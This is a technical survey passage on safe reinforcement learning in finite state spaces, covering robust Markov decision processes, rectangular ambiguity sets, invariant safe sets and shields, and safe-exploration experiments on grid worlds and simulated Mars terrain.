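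For linear plants, some methods need no stabilising controller at the start. Dean and colleagues estimate A and B from repeated experiments, bound the estimation error, and design a robust controller for every plant within that bound. In their simulations, controllers designed for the estimate alone often failed to stabilise the true plant, even with plenty of data, while the robust design succeeded with few observations. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) gives another such method. The number of samples it needs to reach accuracy ε grows roughly as 1/ε².

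The theoretical error bounds for linear plants are also loose. With two states, one input and noise a tenth as strong as the input, Dean and colleagues' bound requires about 6,700 experiments to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in B with 95% confidence. They suggest instead estimating the error with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on simulated data.

The greater difference is in where the data can come from. An engineer can test the cart's motor with small inputs in the middle of the track, and the resulting model also covers the ends. A tabular learner can find out what happens when the cart moves outwards from the last cell only by making that move. Experiments on linear plants can be dangerous too, because an unstable state grows while the learner collects data. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* describes a method meant to limit this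 growth by first learning to control the unstable part of the plant.

### When every action might fail

Robust MPC keeps the system within its limits for every disturbance in W. In a table of states, the corresponding requirement is that every next state with positive probability is safe. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use a requirement of this kind in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, accepting an action only if a safety controller can continue from every possible next state.

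On the track with three cells, the cart never falls if it always heads back to the middle and the disturbance is at most one cell. Suppose a gust of two cells, in either direction, occurs with probability 0.0001 per step. Every action in every cell can then end in a fall. A cart that always heads back still survives 100 steps with 99% probability, while a cart that never moves usually falls long before that. Both policies violate the requirement that the cart never fall, so the requirement can't be used to identify the better one.

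Control engineers face the same difficulty when the disturbance w is Gaussian, and they usually avoid it by arguing from physics that w is bounded. In a tabular problem, the designer has to state which transitions are impossible. Data cannot establish this, because the upper bound on the probability of a fall stays positive however many trials pass without one. A learner that relies only on counts must therefore either accept some risk or reject every action.

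Worst-case safety becomes impossible when no one can rule out the dangerous transitions. Randomness alone does not make it impossible, since the cart's original disturbance was random too. Jin and colleagues assume a model that contains exactly the transitions that can occur, and they distinguish a transition that is impossible in the environment from one that merely has probability zero.

### Staying near a target or collecting reward

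Stability is defined relative to a target state. Vernade and colleagues explain why LQR control achieves stability while minimising a cost. Without disturbances, the optimal cost-to-go falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step, so it is a Lyapunov function.

An arbitrary reward does not provide such a function. For example, a delivery robot earns the most reward by moving constantly between the depot and its customers, so it has no state to settle in.

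With discounting, a finite cost does not guarantee stability even for a linear plant, as Dean and colleagues point out. For the plant x⁺ = 1.05x + u, with a cost that weights u² 1,000 times as heavily as x², the optimal rule without discounting brings the state 5.6% closer to zero at every step. With γ = 0.9, the optimal rule is about u = −0.027x, and the state grows by 2.3% per step. The discounted cost remains finite because the discount weights shrink faster than the squared state grows.

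This mismatch is easier to remove than the others, because the designer chooses the reward. Suppose the reward is zero in a target state that the system never leaves, and negative in every other state. If the best expected total reward without discounting is finite, it rises on average at every step until the system reaches the target. A single unlucky transition can still lower it, and the designer must still handle forbidden states separately. Control engineers also pursue goals other than holding a set point, as in economic MPC.

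### Adding distances to the table

In many tables the states have coordinates, which could restore some of the arithmetic that a plain table lacks. The 25 states might form a five-by-five grid, so that the designer can subtract one position from another. Suppose also that the disturbance either leaves the robot alone or pushes it one cell in one of four directions, with the same probabilities everywhere. The model then has four free probabilities instead of 2,400, and every observed transition helps estimate all of them. By the Weissman bound, about 32,000 samples in total are enough to limit the misplaced probability to 0.01, compared with ten million for the plain table.

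But the assumption can be wrong. The robot might slip 20% of the time in one icy cell and never elsewhere. If it visits all cells equally often, it slips in 0.8% of steps overall, so a model fitted to the combined data underestimates the chance of slipping in the icy cell by a factor of 25. A weaker assumption, that neighbouring cells behave similarly, allows for gradual changes but not for a ledge between two cells. Some safe exploration methods make this kind of assumption by using a Gaussian process.

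A formula can also relate the states to one another. For pest control, Petrik suggests predicting the next population from the current population x as αx + βx² plus noise. This model has only two coefficients to estimate from data, and it covers populations that no one has observed, provided the formula holds there.

Even when the states have coordinates, parts of the tube method still fail. A feedback gain of −0.5 may produce an input of half a move, which is not an available action on a grid. The planner also has to choose among discrete actions, so the planning problem is no longer a quadratic programme over a continuous range of inputs.

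### Cutting a continuous plant into cells

The other way to apply tabular methods is to divide a continuous plant's state space into cells, as with the cart's track. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that tabular methods have strong theoretical guarantees but work only for small state and action spaces. A vehicle moving in three dimensions has three position and three velocity coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals gives a million cells, and with four actions the table has four million rows.

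If any cell could follow any other, the Weissman bound would require about 3.5 billion samples per row to limit the misplaced probability to 0.01. If the designer knows that the vehicle can only stay in its cell or move to an adjacent one, each row has 729 possible successors, and the bound still requires about 2.5 million samples per row, or ten trillion for the whole table.

Dividing the track into cells also discards information about the cart's exact position. Ten equal cells from −1 to 1 are each 0.2 wide, so taking the cell's center as the cart's position can give an error of 0.1, as much as the largest disturbance in the robust MPC example. Two carts in the same cell can reach different cells after the same input and the same disturbance. The next cell therefore depends on more than the current cell and the action, and the table is no longer an exact MDP.

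A safety guarantee must cover every position within a cell. The designer needs a model of the continuous plant, or a bound on how fast it moves, to determine which cells the plant can enter next. A designer who has either may be able to use robust MPC directly, without the grid.

A table for a continuous plant need not be a uniform grid or enormous. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) uses earlier tasks to learn how to group continuous states into a small table, and Q-learning on this table then learns new continuous control tasks with few samples. However, the result concerns reward, not constraints, and the grouping relies on experience from related tasks.

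### What still works on a table

Worst-case planning needs no arithmetic on states. The opponent that chose a disturbance in the cart's game can, on a table, choose the next state from a list or the transition probabilities from a set. If it can choose separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity, a robust version of the Bellman equation applies. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) points out that algorithms of this kind have been limited to tabular or small problems. Tabular problems are also where H-infinity control and tubes do not apply.

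Invariance carries over too, because a robust invariant set can be a list of states. For the cart on three cells with its original disturbance, the designer has to check nine combinations of cell and action. The only actions certain to keep the cart on the track are moving inwards from an end cell and staying put in the middle cell. This check does not involve the penalty for falling, so a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, would have stopped the policy of never moving, even though that policy was optimal when the penalty was 5.

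Replanning is also possible. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits it for MPC's frequent success with inaccurate models. Jin and colleagues combine replanning with a shield for Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns from steps simulated with a model of its environment. If the current policy might take the agent out of the safe set within the next N steps, their algorithm copies the Q-table entries for the states the agent could reach within N + 1 steps. It then updates the copy using simulated steps in which safe actions replace unsafe ones, and the agent uses the copy to choose its real action.

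The shield checks this action again and replaces it if necessary. Because the agent takes only verified actions, it provably never violates the constraints if it starts in a state from which the safety controller works. The designer still has to supply that controller and the list of possible transitions. A longer planning horizon can improve the agent's choice among safe actions, but it cannot replace the controller or the list.

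## Proofs for tables: robust Markov decision processes and safe sets

Robust MPC plans for every disturbance in a given set, and a robust MDP applies the same idea to a table of states. The designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of them. But a policy with a good worst-case return can still enter a forbidden state. To rule that out, the designer needs the finite counterpart of a robust invariant set, which a simple algorithm can find from a list of possible transitions.

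### The robust Bellman equation

For each state s and action a, let P(s, a) be the set of all rows of next-state probabilities that the designer considers possible. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ minₚ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where p ranges over P(s, a). Without the minimum, this would be the ordinary Bellman equation. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gave a general theory, and Nilim and El Ghaoui worked on the same problem independently. Both papers appeared in journals in 2005. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient algorithms for ambiguity sets based on statistical data, but criticises their early report for not proving that the equation gives the worst-case return.

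Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), choose the ambiguity set so that it contains the true transition probabilities with a stated confidence. A policy's worst-case return over this set is then a lower bound on its true expected return with the same confidence. A learner can build such a set from the L1 bounds it gets by counting transitions.

For L1 sets, the minimum is easy to find. Petrik gives the example of a row (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) whose next states have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the nominal expected value is 2.6. If the L1 error can be as large as 0.4, moving 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worst gives the worst row, (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3), with an expected value of 2.0. In general, a program sorts the next states by value and shifts probability from the top of the list to the bottom until it has used up the allowed error.

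The time a robust update takes depends heavily on the algorithm. In Petrik's inventory problem with 200 states and actions, one robust update of all values took 1.1 minutes with a general linear programming solver and 0.6 seconds with a specialised method. An ordinary update took 0.04 seconds.

To solve the robust equation, a computer starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, as in the ordinary case. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For any fixed p, the two brackets then differ by at most γd, because the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the minimum over p and the maximum over a cannot widen this gap. Each application therefore multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ. This makes the right-hand side a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution, and the error of any guess shrinks at least this fast. With γ =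 0.9, 66 applications reduce the error by a factor of at least 1,000.

In Iyengar's tests on random problems, the robust and ordinary versions needed about the same number of iterations, but the robust version took about twice as long with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

### A game against nature

The contraction argument shows that the equation has exactly one solution, but not that this solution is the worst-case return. The proof that it is uses a game like the one behind H-infinity control. The planner chooses actions, and nature chooses a row of probabilities from P(s, a) after seeing the state and the action.

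Suppose the planner always takes an action that attains the maximum in the equation. Then the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state is at least V(s), whichever row nature chooses. Applying this bound n times shows that the expected discounted rewards over n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected value of the final state, are at least V(s). The last term goes to zero as n grows, so the policy guarantees an expected return of at least V(s).

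If nature always chooses a row that attains the minimum, then by the same argument with the inequalities reversed, no policy can achieve a return above V(s), even if its actions depend on the full history. V(s) is therefore the best return that any policy can guarantee.

The planner's guaranteed return holds even if the transition probabilities change at every visit to a state, and a single fixed table is enough to prevent any higher guarantee. The guaranteed return is therefore the same whether the true probabilities are fixed or changing. Iyengar adds that a planner facing a fixed but unknown table should not limit itself to policies that ignore the past. Learning can raise the actual return if the true table is not the worst one, but it cannot raise the guaranteed return.

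### Two forms of rectangularity

Nature's strategy combines the worst row for each state and action into one table, so the proof requires the ambiguity set to contain that table. The set is (s, a)-rectangular if it contains every table formed by choosing each row separately from its own P(s, a).

Under s-rectangularity, nature still chooses separately for each state, but the rows for different actions in the same state can depend on one another. In game terms, nature chooses these rows without knowing which action the planner will draw. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) therefore relates (s, a)-rectangular problems to perfect-information games and s-rectangular problems to simultaneous-move games.

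A planner who moves at the same time as nature may do better by choosing actions at random. Grand-Clément uses an example MDP in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while the other action has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, a policy that always takes the same action guarantees a return of only 0, because that action may always lead to the bad state. Tossing a coin leads to the good state half of the time whatever p is, which guarantees a return of 2.37 with γ = 0.9. Under an (s, a)-rectangular model, tossing a coin would also guarantee only 0, because the model allows both actions to lead to the bad state.

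The robust Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets therefore maximises over probabilities d(a) of choosing each action:

V(s) = max_d minₚ Σ d(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ pₐ(s′) V(s′) ]

Here the minimum is jointly over all the rows pₐ for state s. The right-hand side is again a contraction. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) reports that with (s, a)-rectangular sets, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. With convex s-rectangular sets, it reports that an optimal policy may have to randomise but still needs no memory.

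Petrik's pest-control example shows how much the choice can matter. When each row can have an L1 error of up to 0.05, the best (s, a)-robust policy earns $7,125 under the nominal model and loses $27 in the worst case. When all the treatments in a state instead share a total error limit of 0.05, the best policy earns $7,306 under the nominal model and $3,942 in the worst case. The worst-case improvement must come from randomising, because if a policy always uses the same treatment in a given state, the whole error can fall on that treatment and sharing the limit does not help. The $3,942 guarantee does not hold if the errors of different treatments are unrelated.

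Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, develop a common solution method for a broad class of such problems. The computational complexity of exact solutions is harder to classify than that of approximate ones. For (s, a)-rectangular sets given by linear inequalities, Suilen and Pérez prove that evaluating a policy exactly takes polynomial time, as does finding an optimal policy if the discount factor is fixed. An algorithm that stays polynomial when the discount factor is part of the input would also solve parity games, a class of games on graphs, in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question.

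### Why other ambiguity sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a theorem by Wiesemann and colleagues for this result, whose proof uses integer feasibility problems.

It is NP-hard to decide whether m unknowns x₁, …, xₘ, each either 0 or 1, can satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. We can build a table from this problem with a pair of states for each unknown xⱼ. The process starts in the first state of a randomly chosen pair, moves to the second with probability xⱼ, and otherwise stops. From the second state, it collects a reward of 1 with probability 1 − xⱼ and otherwise stops. The ambiguity set contains all tables in which the xⱼ lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the inequalities.

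There is only one policy, because there is nothing to choose. Its expected return is proportional to

Σ xⱼ(1 − xⱼ)

This sum is zero exactly when every xⱼ is 0 or 1. The worst-case return is therefore zero if the integer problem has a solution and positive otherwise, so a fast method for computing worst-case returns would also solve the integer problem.

The difficulty comes from using the same xⱼ in two different states. In a rectangular model, nature could set the probability to 0 in the first state of every pair without affecting the second. The worst-case return would then always be zero, which is trivial to calculate but does not answer the original question.

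Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that (s, a)- and s-rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming works for every reward function. Other sets can work if the reward does not depend on the next state, such as r-rectangular sets, in which every row is a fixed mixture of a few unknown distributions. For each known set of this kind, however, a policy has the same worst-case return as it does over the smallest rectangular set containing the original set, so the guarantee is no less conservative.

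Searching directly over policies does not avoid the problem either. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, refute earlier claims, including one by Kitamura, that a gradient method finds nearly optimal policies for general ambiguity sets. In their counterexample, which has three states, two actions and only two possible tables, the search can get stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard when the ambiguity set is a finite list of tables, even though a computer can easily evaluate a given policy by trying each table.

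The general hardness result does not apply to all non-rectangular sets. In *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) identify a manageable class, defined by a bound on the total size of the error.

### What rectangularity costs

A rectangular set can include tables the designer knows are impossible. Suppose a robot must pass two ledges that face in opposite directions, and the prevailing wind is unknown. The robot falls from the first ledge with probability q and from the second with probability 0.1 − q, where q lies between 0 and 0.1. Its total risk of falling is at most 10%. A rectangular model lets the wind blow the wrong way at both ledges, which raises the worst-case risk to 19%. If crossing is worth 10, falling is worth −50 and there is no discounting, the true worst-case expected return is 4, but the rectangular model gives −1.4.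 A robust planner using this model would not send the robot across, although crossing has a positive expected return in any wind.

Iyengar gives an example in which a rectangular model contradicts what the planner knows. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion. But a rectangular model allows one proportion for the first announcement and another for the second. If the number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60, the implied probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1.

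The size of the ambiguity set also matters. In the pest-control example, a policy designed for L1 errors of up to 0.4 loses $622 even if the nominal model is exact. Rectangularity is more plausible when the errors in different states have separate causes. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where conditions may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with data networks, where a packet can return to a node before anything has changed.

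### Continuous states

The theory doesn't require a table, but a table makes the equation easy to solve. With continuous states, a program has to approximate V, for example by a weighted sum of known functions, and the update combined with this approximation may no longer be a contraction. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods with global guarantees therefore needed restrictive assumptions about the discount factor or the size of the ambiguity set.

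Li and colleagues instead assume that the true transition probabilities in each state are a mixture of those in a finite number of simulators. For a warehouse, the simulators might represent low, normal and peak demand. The mixture can vary independently from state to state, which makes the set s-rectangular. The number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best worst-case return grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

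The bound does not include the error from approximating V. The samples come from the simulators rather than the real plant, which avoids dangerous experiments, but the guarantee covers the plant only if some mixture of the simulators describes it in every state. The method therefore suits a designer who has a good physical model with a few unknown parameters, but does not help a learner who starts with an empty table.

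### A good worst case that includes a fall

A robot can reach a goal worth 10 by a short path or a detour. The short path takes one step, but the robot falls off a cliff, at a value of −50, with a probability p between 0.01 and 0.1. The detour takes two steps and carries no risk. With γ = 0.9, the short path is worth

0.9 [(1 − p) · 10 − p · 50] = 9 − 54p

and the detour is worth 0.81 · 10 = 8.1. At p = 0.01 the short path is better, at 8.46. In the worst case, p = 0.1, it is worth only 3.6. The robust policy therefore takes the detour, which costs the robot just 0.36 if the true risk is 0.01.

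Now suppose that the goal is worth 100 and the detour takes four steps.

| | Short path, p = 0.01 | Short path, p = 0.1 | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal worth 10, detour of two steps | 8.46 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Goal worth 100, detour of four steps | 88.65 | 76.5 | 65.6 |

The robust policy now takes the short path, although the robot may fall with a probability of 10%. If it makes ten such trips and someone replaces it after each fall, the chance of at least one fall is 65%. The policy does have the highest worst-case expected return, but a robust MDP protects only that return, which averages over falls and all other outcomes.

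A larger penalty can change the decision. In the second case, the robust policy takes the detour if the penalty for falling exceeds 171. But the required penalty grows in proportion to the reward for reaching the goal, so a designer who later raises that reward may make the robot unsafe without noticing, a problem that a separate constraint does not have.

### Deleting unsafe states

For a guarantee that holds in every run, the designer needs only a list of the next states that are possible after each action, without their probabilities. The following algorithm finds all states from which the robot can stay safe forever:

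1. Start with the set of all allowed states.
2. Delete every state in which each action has at least one possible next state outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

The algorithm must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. With 25 states, there can be at most 26 rounds.

Every surviving state has at least one action whose possible next states all survive too, since otherwise the last round would have deleted it. A robot that starts in a surviving state and takes such an action at every step never leaves the set of surviving states, so the set is robustly invariant.

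The algorithm also deletes only states that no policy can keep safe. It deletes a state only if every action there may lead to a forbidden state or to one deleted in an earlier round. Nature can therefore force the robot out of the allowed states within k steps from any state deleted in round k, whatever the policy. The remaining states thus form the largest robust invariant set within the allowed states.

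Bertsekas and Rhodes used the same backward calculation for continuous plants, where it may never finish because a region can keep shrinking forever.

Suppose a robot moves along four cells towards a cliff just beyond cell 4. In each cell it is either standing or moving, which gives eight states. A standing robot can stay where it is or set off to the next cell, where it will still be moving. A moving robot can keep moving to the next cell or brake. The ground is icy, so a robot that brakes stops one or two cells further on.

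In round 1, the algorithm deletes the state "moving in cell 4", because both actions lead over the edge. It keeps "moving in cell 3", because the robot can still drive on to cell 4. In round 2, driving on leads to the deleted state and braking may lead over the edge, so the algorithm deletes "moving in cell 3" too. Round 3 deletes nothing, because a robot moving in cell 2 can brake and come to rest in cell 3 or 4.

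### The shield and its list

A shield permits only the actions whose possible next states have all survived. In this example, it forces a robot moving in cell 2 to brake and lets a standing robot start only in cell 1. Every surviving state has at least one permitted action. The shield blocks no action that a safe policy could use, because every blocked action may lead to a state from which nature can force a violation.

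The surviving states and permitted actions form a smaller MDP. A planner can solve the robust Bellman equation on it to get the best worst-case return among policies that are certain to stay safe. In the second cliff example, the shield blocks the short path and leaves the detour, worth 65.6. Requiring guaranteed safety therefore lowers the worst-case return by 10.9, or the actual return by 23 if the true risk is 0.01. A learner can also run Q-learning on the smaller MDP without taking a blocked action.

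All of this depends on knowing every possible next state in advance. If the designer assumes that a braking robot always stops after one cell, the algorithm keeps "moving in cell 3" in the safe set, and the first longer slide from there takes the robot over the edge. Listing too many transitions is safe but restrictive, because each extra transition can remove states from the safe set but never add any.

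The restriction can be severe. Suppose that braking takes the robot to the next cell, where it is at rest if the brake worked and still moving if it failed. The algorithm then deletes every state in which the robot is moving, from cell 4 back to cell 1. Only the states in which it is at rest remain, and the shield never lets it start moving. If each attempt to brake fails independently with a probability of 0.001, a robot that starts moving from cell 1 and then brakes at every step would go over the edge only once in a million trials. The algorithm does not use these probabilities, so it treats a rare sequence of failures like a common one.

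An L1 ambiguity set causes the same problem. However small the allowed error is, some table in the set gives every next state a positive probability, including the forbidden ones, so the algorithm deletes every state in the first round. A designer who wants to use both methods has to restrict the ambiguity set by specifying which transitions are impossible.

### Limits on the probability of harm

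If no policy is certain to be safe, a planner can look for the one with the highest worst-case probability of staying safe. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, 2026) solve such problems exactly for (s, a)-rectangular sets given by linear inequalities. The objectives are logical conditions on the whole run, such as never leaving a set of states, eventually reaching a goal or returning to a charging station again and again. They prove that both the planner and nature have deterministic, memoryless optimal strategies.

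Their algorithm repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy until no improvement is left. On two of three benchmarks, it scaled much better than translating the problem into an ordinary game, but it was slower on the third, where each action had few possible outcomes.

For the cart with rare two-cell gusts, the probability of never falling cannot rank the policies either, because it is zero under every policy. A task that ends, such as reaching a depot without falling, avoids this problem.

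A constrained robust MDP is a compromise between maximising the return and ruling out every fall. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) proposes a form in which each state has a safety cost as well as an ordinary one. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case return among those whose worst-case expected safety cost stays within a budget.

In the second cliff example, let a fall have a safety cost of 1, so that the expected cost is the probability of falling. A budget of 0.1 allows the short path, and a budget of zero allows only the detour. With a budget of 0.05, the best policy chooses between them with a fair coin toss. Its worst-case return is 71.1 and its worst-case risk is 5%, but whenever the coin selects the short path, the robot's risk is up to 10%. For the robot with the unreliable brake, a budget of one in 100,000 would allow a single trip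 from cell 1 that the shield forbids.

Russel and colleagues discount the safety cost like the ordinary one, which can understate the risk of late accidents. With γ = 0.9, a fall after 50 steps counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one, so a policy can meet the budget by postponing the fall. A designer who wants to limit the total probability of a fall should leave the safety cost undiscounted.

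Solving the problem is also harder than solving a robust MDP. The table that is worst for the return may differ from the one that is worst for safety. Russel and colleagues simplify the calculation by using only one of these tables for both, so their algorithm may underestimate the worst case for either return or safety. It also converges only to a local solution. They tested it on an inventory problem but reported only returns, not safety costs, so the test does not show whether the policy stayed within its budget.

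Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard even with (s, a)-rectangular transitions if nature can also choose among several cost functions. Keeping several worst-case costs within their limits at once is one such problem. Rectangularity therefore makes the worst-case return tractable, but not every combination of return and safety limits.

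## Experiments in finite worlds: exploring without reaching unsafe states

Unless a designer can list every possible transition and delete the unsafe states before learning starts, the learner has to find out which states are dangerous while it moves among them. Researchers have tested ways of doing this in grid worlds and on maps of Mars, and each method starts with some knowledge that an empty table does not contain.

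### Being able to return

Many exploration algorithms are guaranteed to find good policies, but the proofs usually assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the learner can recover from every mistake, which is not true of a helicopter that crashes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) reject the assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* because most physical systems would break before a learner had explored much.

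They instead require that the robot be able to return home. An operator may recall the robot at any time, and a policy is safe at level δ if the robot can then get home with probability at least δ. This probability is an average over the designer's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible transition table.

The designer averages the chance of returning rather than the tables themselves, because averaging the tables can overstate that chance. Suppose the only way home is through a door that either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the averaged table, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

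Removing risky actions from the table does not solve the problem either, because the same action can belong to both safe and unsafe policies. If an action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a safety level of 0.8 allows the robot to take it twice but not three times. The deletion algorithm avoids this difficulty because it allows no risk.

Deciding whether there is a policy that meets a given safety level is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a world in which the way home is open only if a logical formula is true. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easy to check, based on the averaged table with a penalty for each uncertain move. In one grid, the robot had a 0.8 chance of being able to return from a move, but the algorithm allowed the move only at safety levels of 0.6 or less.

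The algorithm first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the safety condition. Moldovan and Abbeel object that robust MDPs do not seem to allow these steps to be separated. The robust Bellman equation uses the table that is worst for a single reward. If that reward is for exploring, the worst table for it may not be the one in which the robot gets stuck.

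In their first experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel used grids from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 cells, with between 20 and 1,000 random worlds for each size. Each cell had a random height from 1 to 5. The robot could descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the cells around it. The baselines included R-max, which gives the learner a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. The safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the map than the baselines did, because they tended to get stuck in places they could not climb out of.

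The second experiment simulated a rover on a real 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into cells of 20 by 20 metres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
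| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A requirement of 0.98 based on the averaged table alone did no better, as the door example suggests. With a requirement of 1, safe exploration was impossible.

The experiment shows that caution can help exploration when mistakes are permanent, but it covers only one map and measures information, not how often a rover gets stuck. The safety level of 0.98 applies to each plan separately, and the rover plans again after every step, so 0.98 is not its probability of getting through all 15,000 steps. Unlike a tabular learner, the rover had a satellite map and could measure heights from a distance.

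### Safety that changes gradually

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies a rover that knows where each action leads but not whether the move is safe. Each state has an unknown safety value, and the rover must visit only states where this value is at least a threshold h. It can measure the value, with some noise, in the states it visits.

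The main assumption is that safety changes gradually. Suppose the value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the rover knows that one state has a value of at least l, a state at distance d from it has a value of at least l − Ld, and is safe if

l − Ld ≥ h

When the safety threshold h is 0 and the safety value changes by at most L = 0.5 per cell, a lower bound l of 1.1 in one cell means that every cell within two steps is safe. The bound comes from a Gaussian process fitted to the measurements.

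The rover must also be able to reach a new state from the old safe set and return without leaving the states it has shown to be safe. Among the states where a good result could enlarge the safe set, it visits the most uncertain one, takes a measurement and repeats the calculation. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the rover never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has found every state it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy.

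This method adds a distance between cells, which a bare table lacks, so it would classify the wrong cells as safe if their coordinates were shuffled. A ledge also violates the assumption, unless L is so large that measuring one cell reveals almost nothing about the next. Turchetta and colleagues say safety cannot be guaranteed without any prior knowledge, for example if the safety value can change abruptly.

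They tested the algorithm on a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. In 525 iterations, the algorithm explored more than 80% of the area it could reach safely and attempted no unsafe action.

Each of the four baselines left out part of the algorithm. A rover that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit tried to cross the edge of a crater. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe action. The fourth stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area, because it did not look for measurements that would enlarge the safe set. The comparison is good evidence that the algorithm needs all of its parts, at least on this map.

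The rover experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem, because it used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. They extended 1.4 standard deviations to either side, and a normally distributed value falls below such an interval about 8% of the time. For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem's formula would have made the intervals more than 300 times as wide by the end of the run. With intervals that wide, the rover would have had little chance of leaving its starting area.

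*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) avoids the slow calculations of Gaussian processes by averaging nearby measurements. The time to update this average doesn't grow with the amount of data. The algorithm still needs a safe starting set, known transitions and a known L. With the paper's settings for a 40-by-40 grid, the error bound is about 0.35 after one measurement and 0.15 after ten. It never falls below 0.08, because the average includes neighbouring cells.

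On a 20-by-20 grid with random safety values, neither this algorithm nor an earlier Gaussian-process method violated the limit, and both found similar rewards. On Martian terrain, where a sixth of the cells were too steep, the new algorithm had no violations and the earlier one had one. A difference of one violation is little evidence of which method is safer. The new algorithm's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method.

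Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm found 1,979 safe states on this terrain, nearly three times the earlier method's 674. But a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different cells, and the comparison of explored areas is unreliable.

The value of L is also a strong assumption about the terrain. The test used 0.08 per cell and measured safety by the tangent of the slope, which meant that level ground could not steepen to the test's 29-degree limit in fewer than seven cells. A rover would need this bound before it arrived.

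### When the transition probabilities are unknown

These algorithms assume that the effect of each action is known. A scheme from 2022 drops this assumption and uses worst-case models to explore. A state counts as known once the learner has tried every action there often enough. In unknown states, the learner tries its least-used actions, but only while an escape policy can still return it to the known states within a cost budget. The planner computes this escape policy for the worst table in an ambiguity set. Exploration has its own policy and reward, so the scheme offers a way around Moldovan and Abbeel's objection.

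The scheme has a proof and a worked example but no experiment. In the example, a robot explores a 10-by-10 grid and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it hits a wall. An expert supplies the minimum distance between opposite walls and an upper limit on how often moves fail. The number of visits the proof requires is polynomial in the size of the problem. For this grid, with rewards of at most 1, 95% confidence and an allowed error of a tenth of the cost budget, the formula still gives almost 10³² visits before a single state counts as known. The budget limits only the expected cost, so the scheme is better suited to preventing minor harms, such as bumping into a wall, than fatal falls.

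Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested Q-learning with unknown transition probabilities in five finite worlds with 202 to 2,000 states. The designer supplied a list of possible transitions, and the program estimated a range for each probability from the learner's experience. After every 1,000 episodes, the program computed a new shield for the worst probabilities in these ranges.

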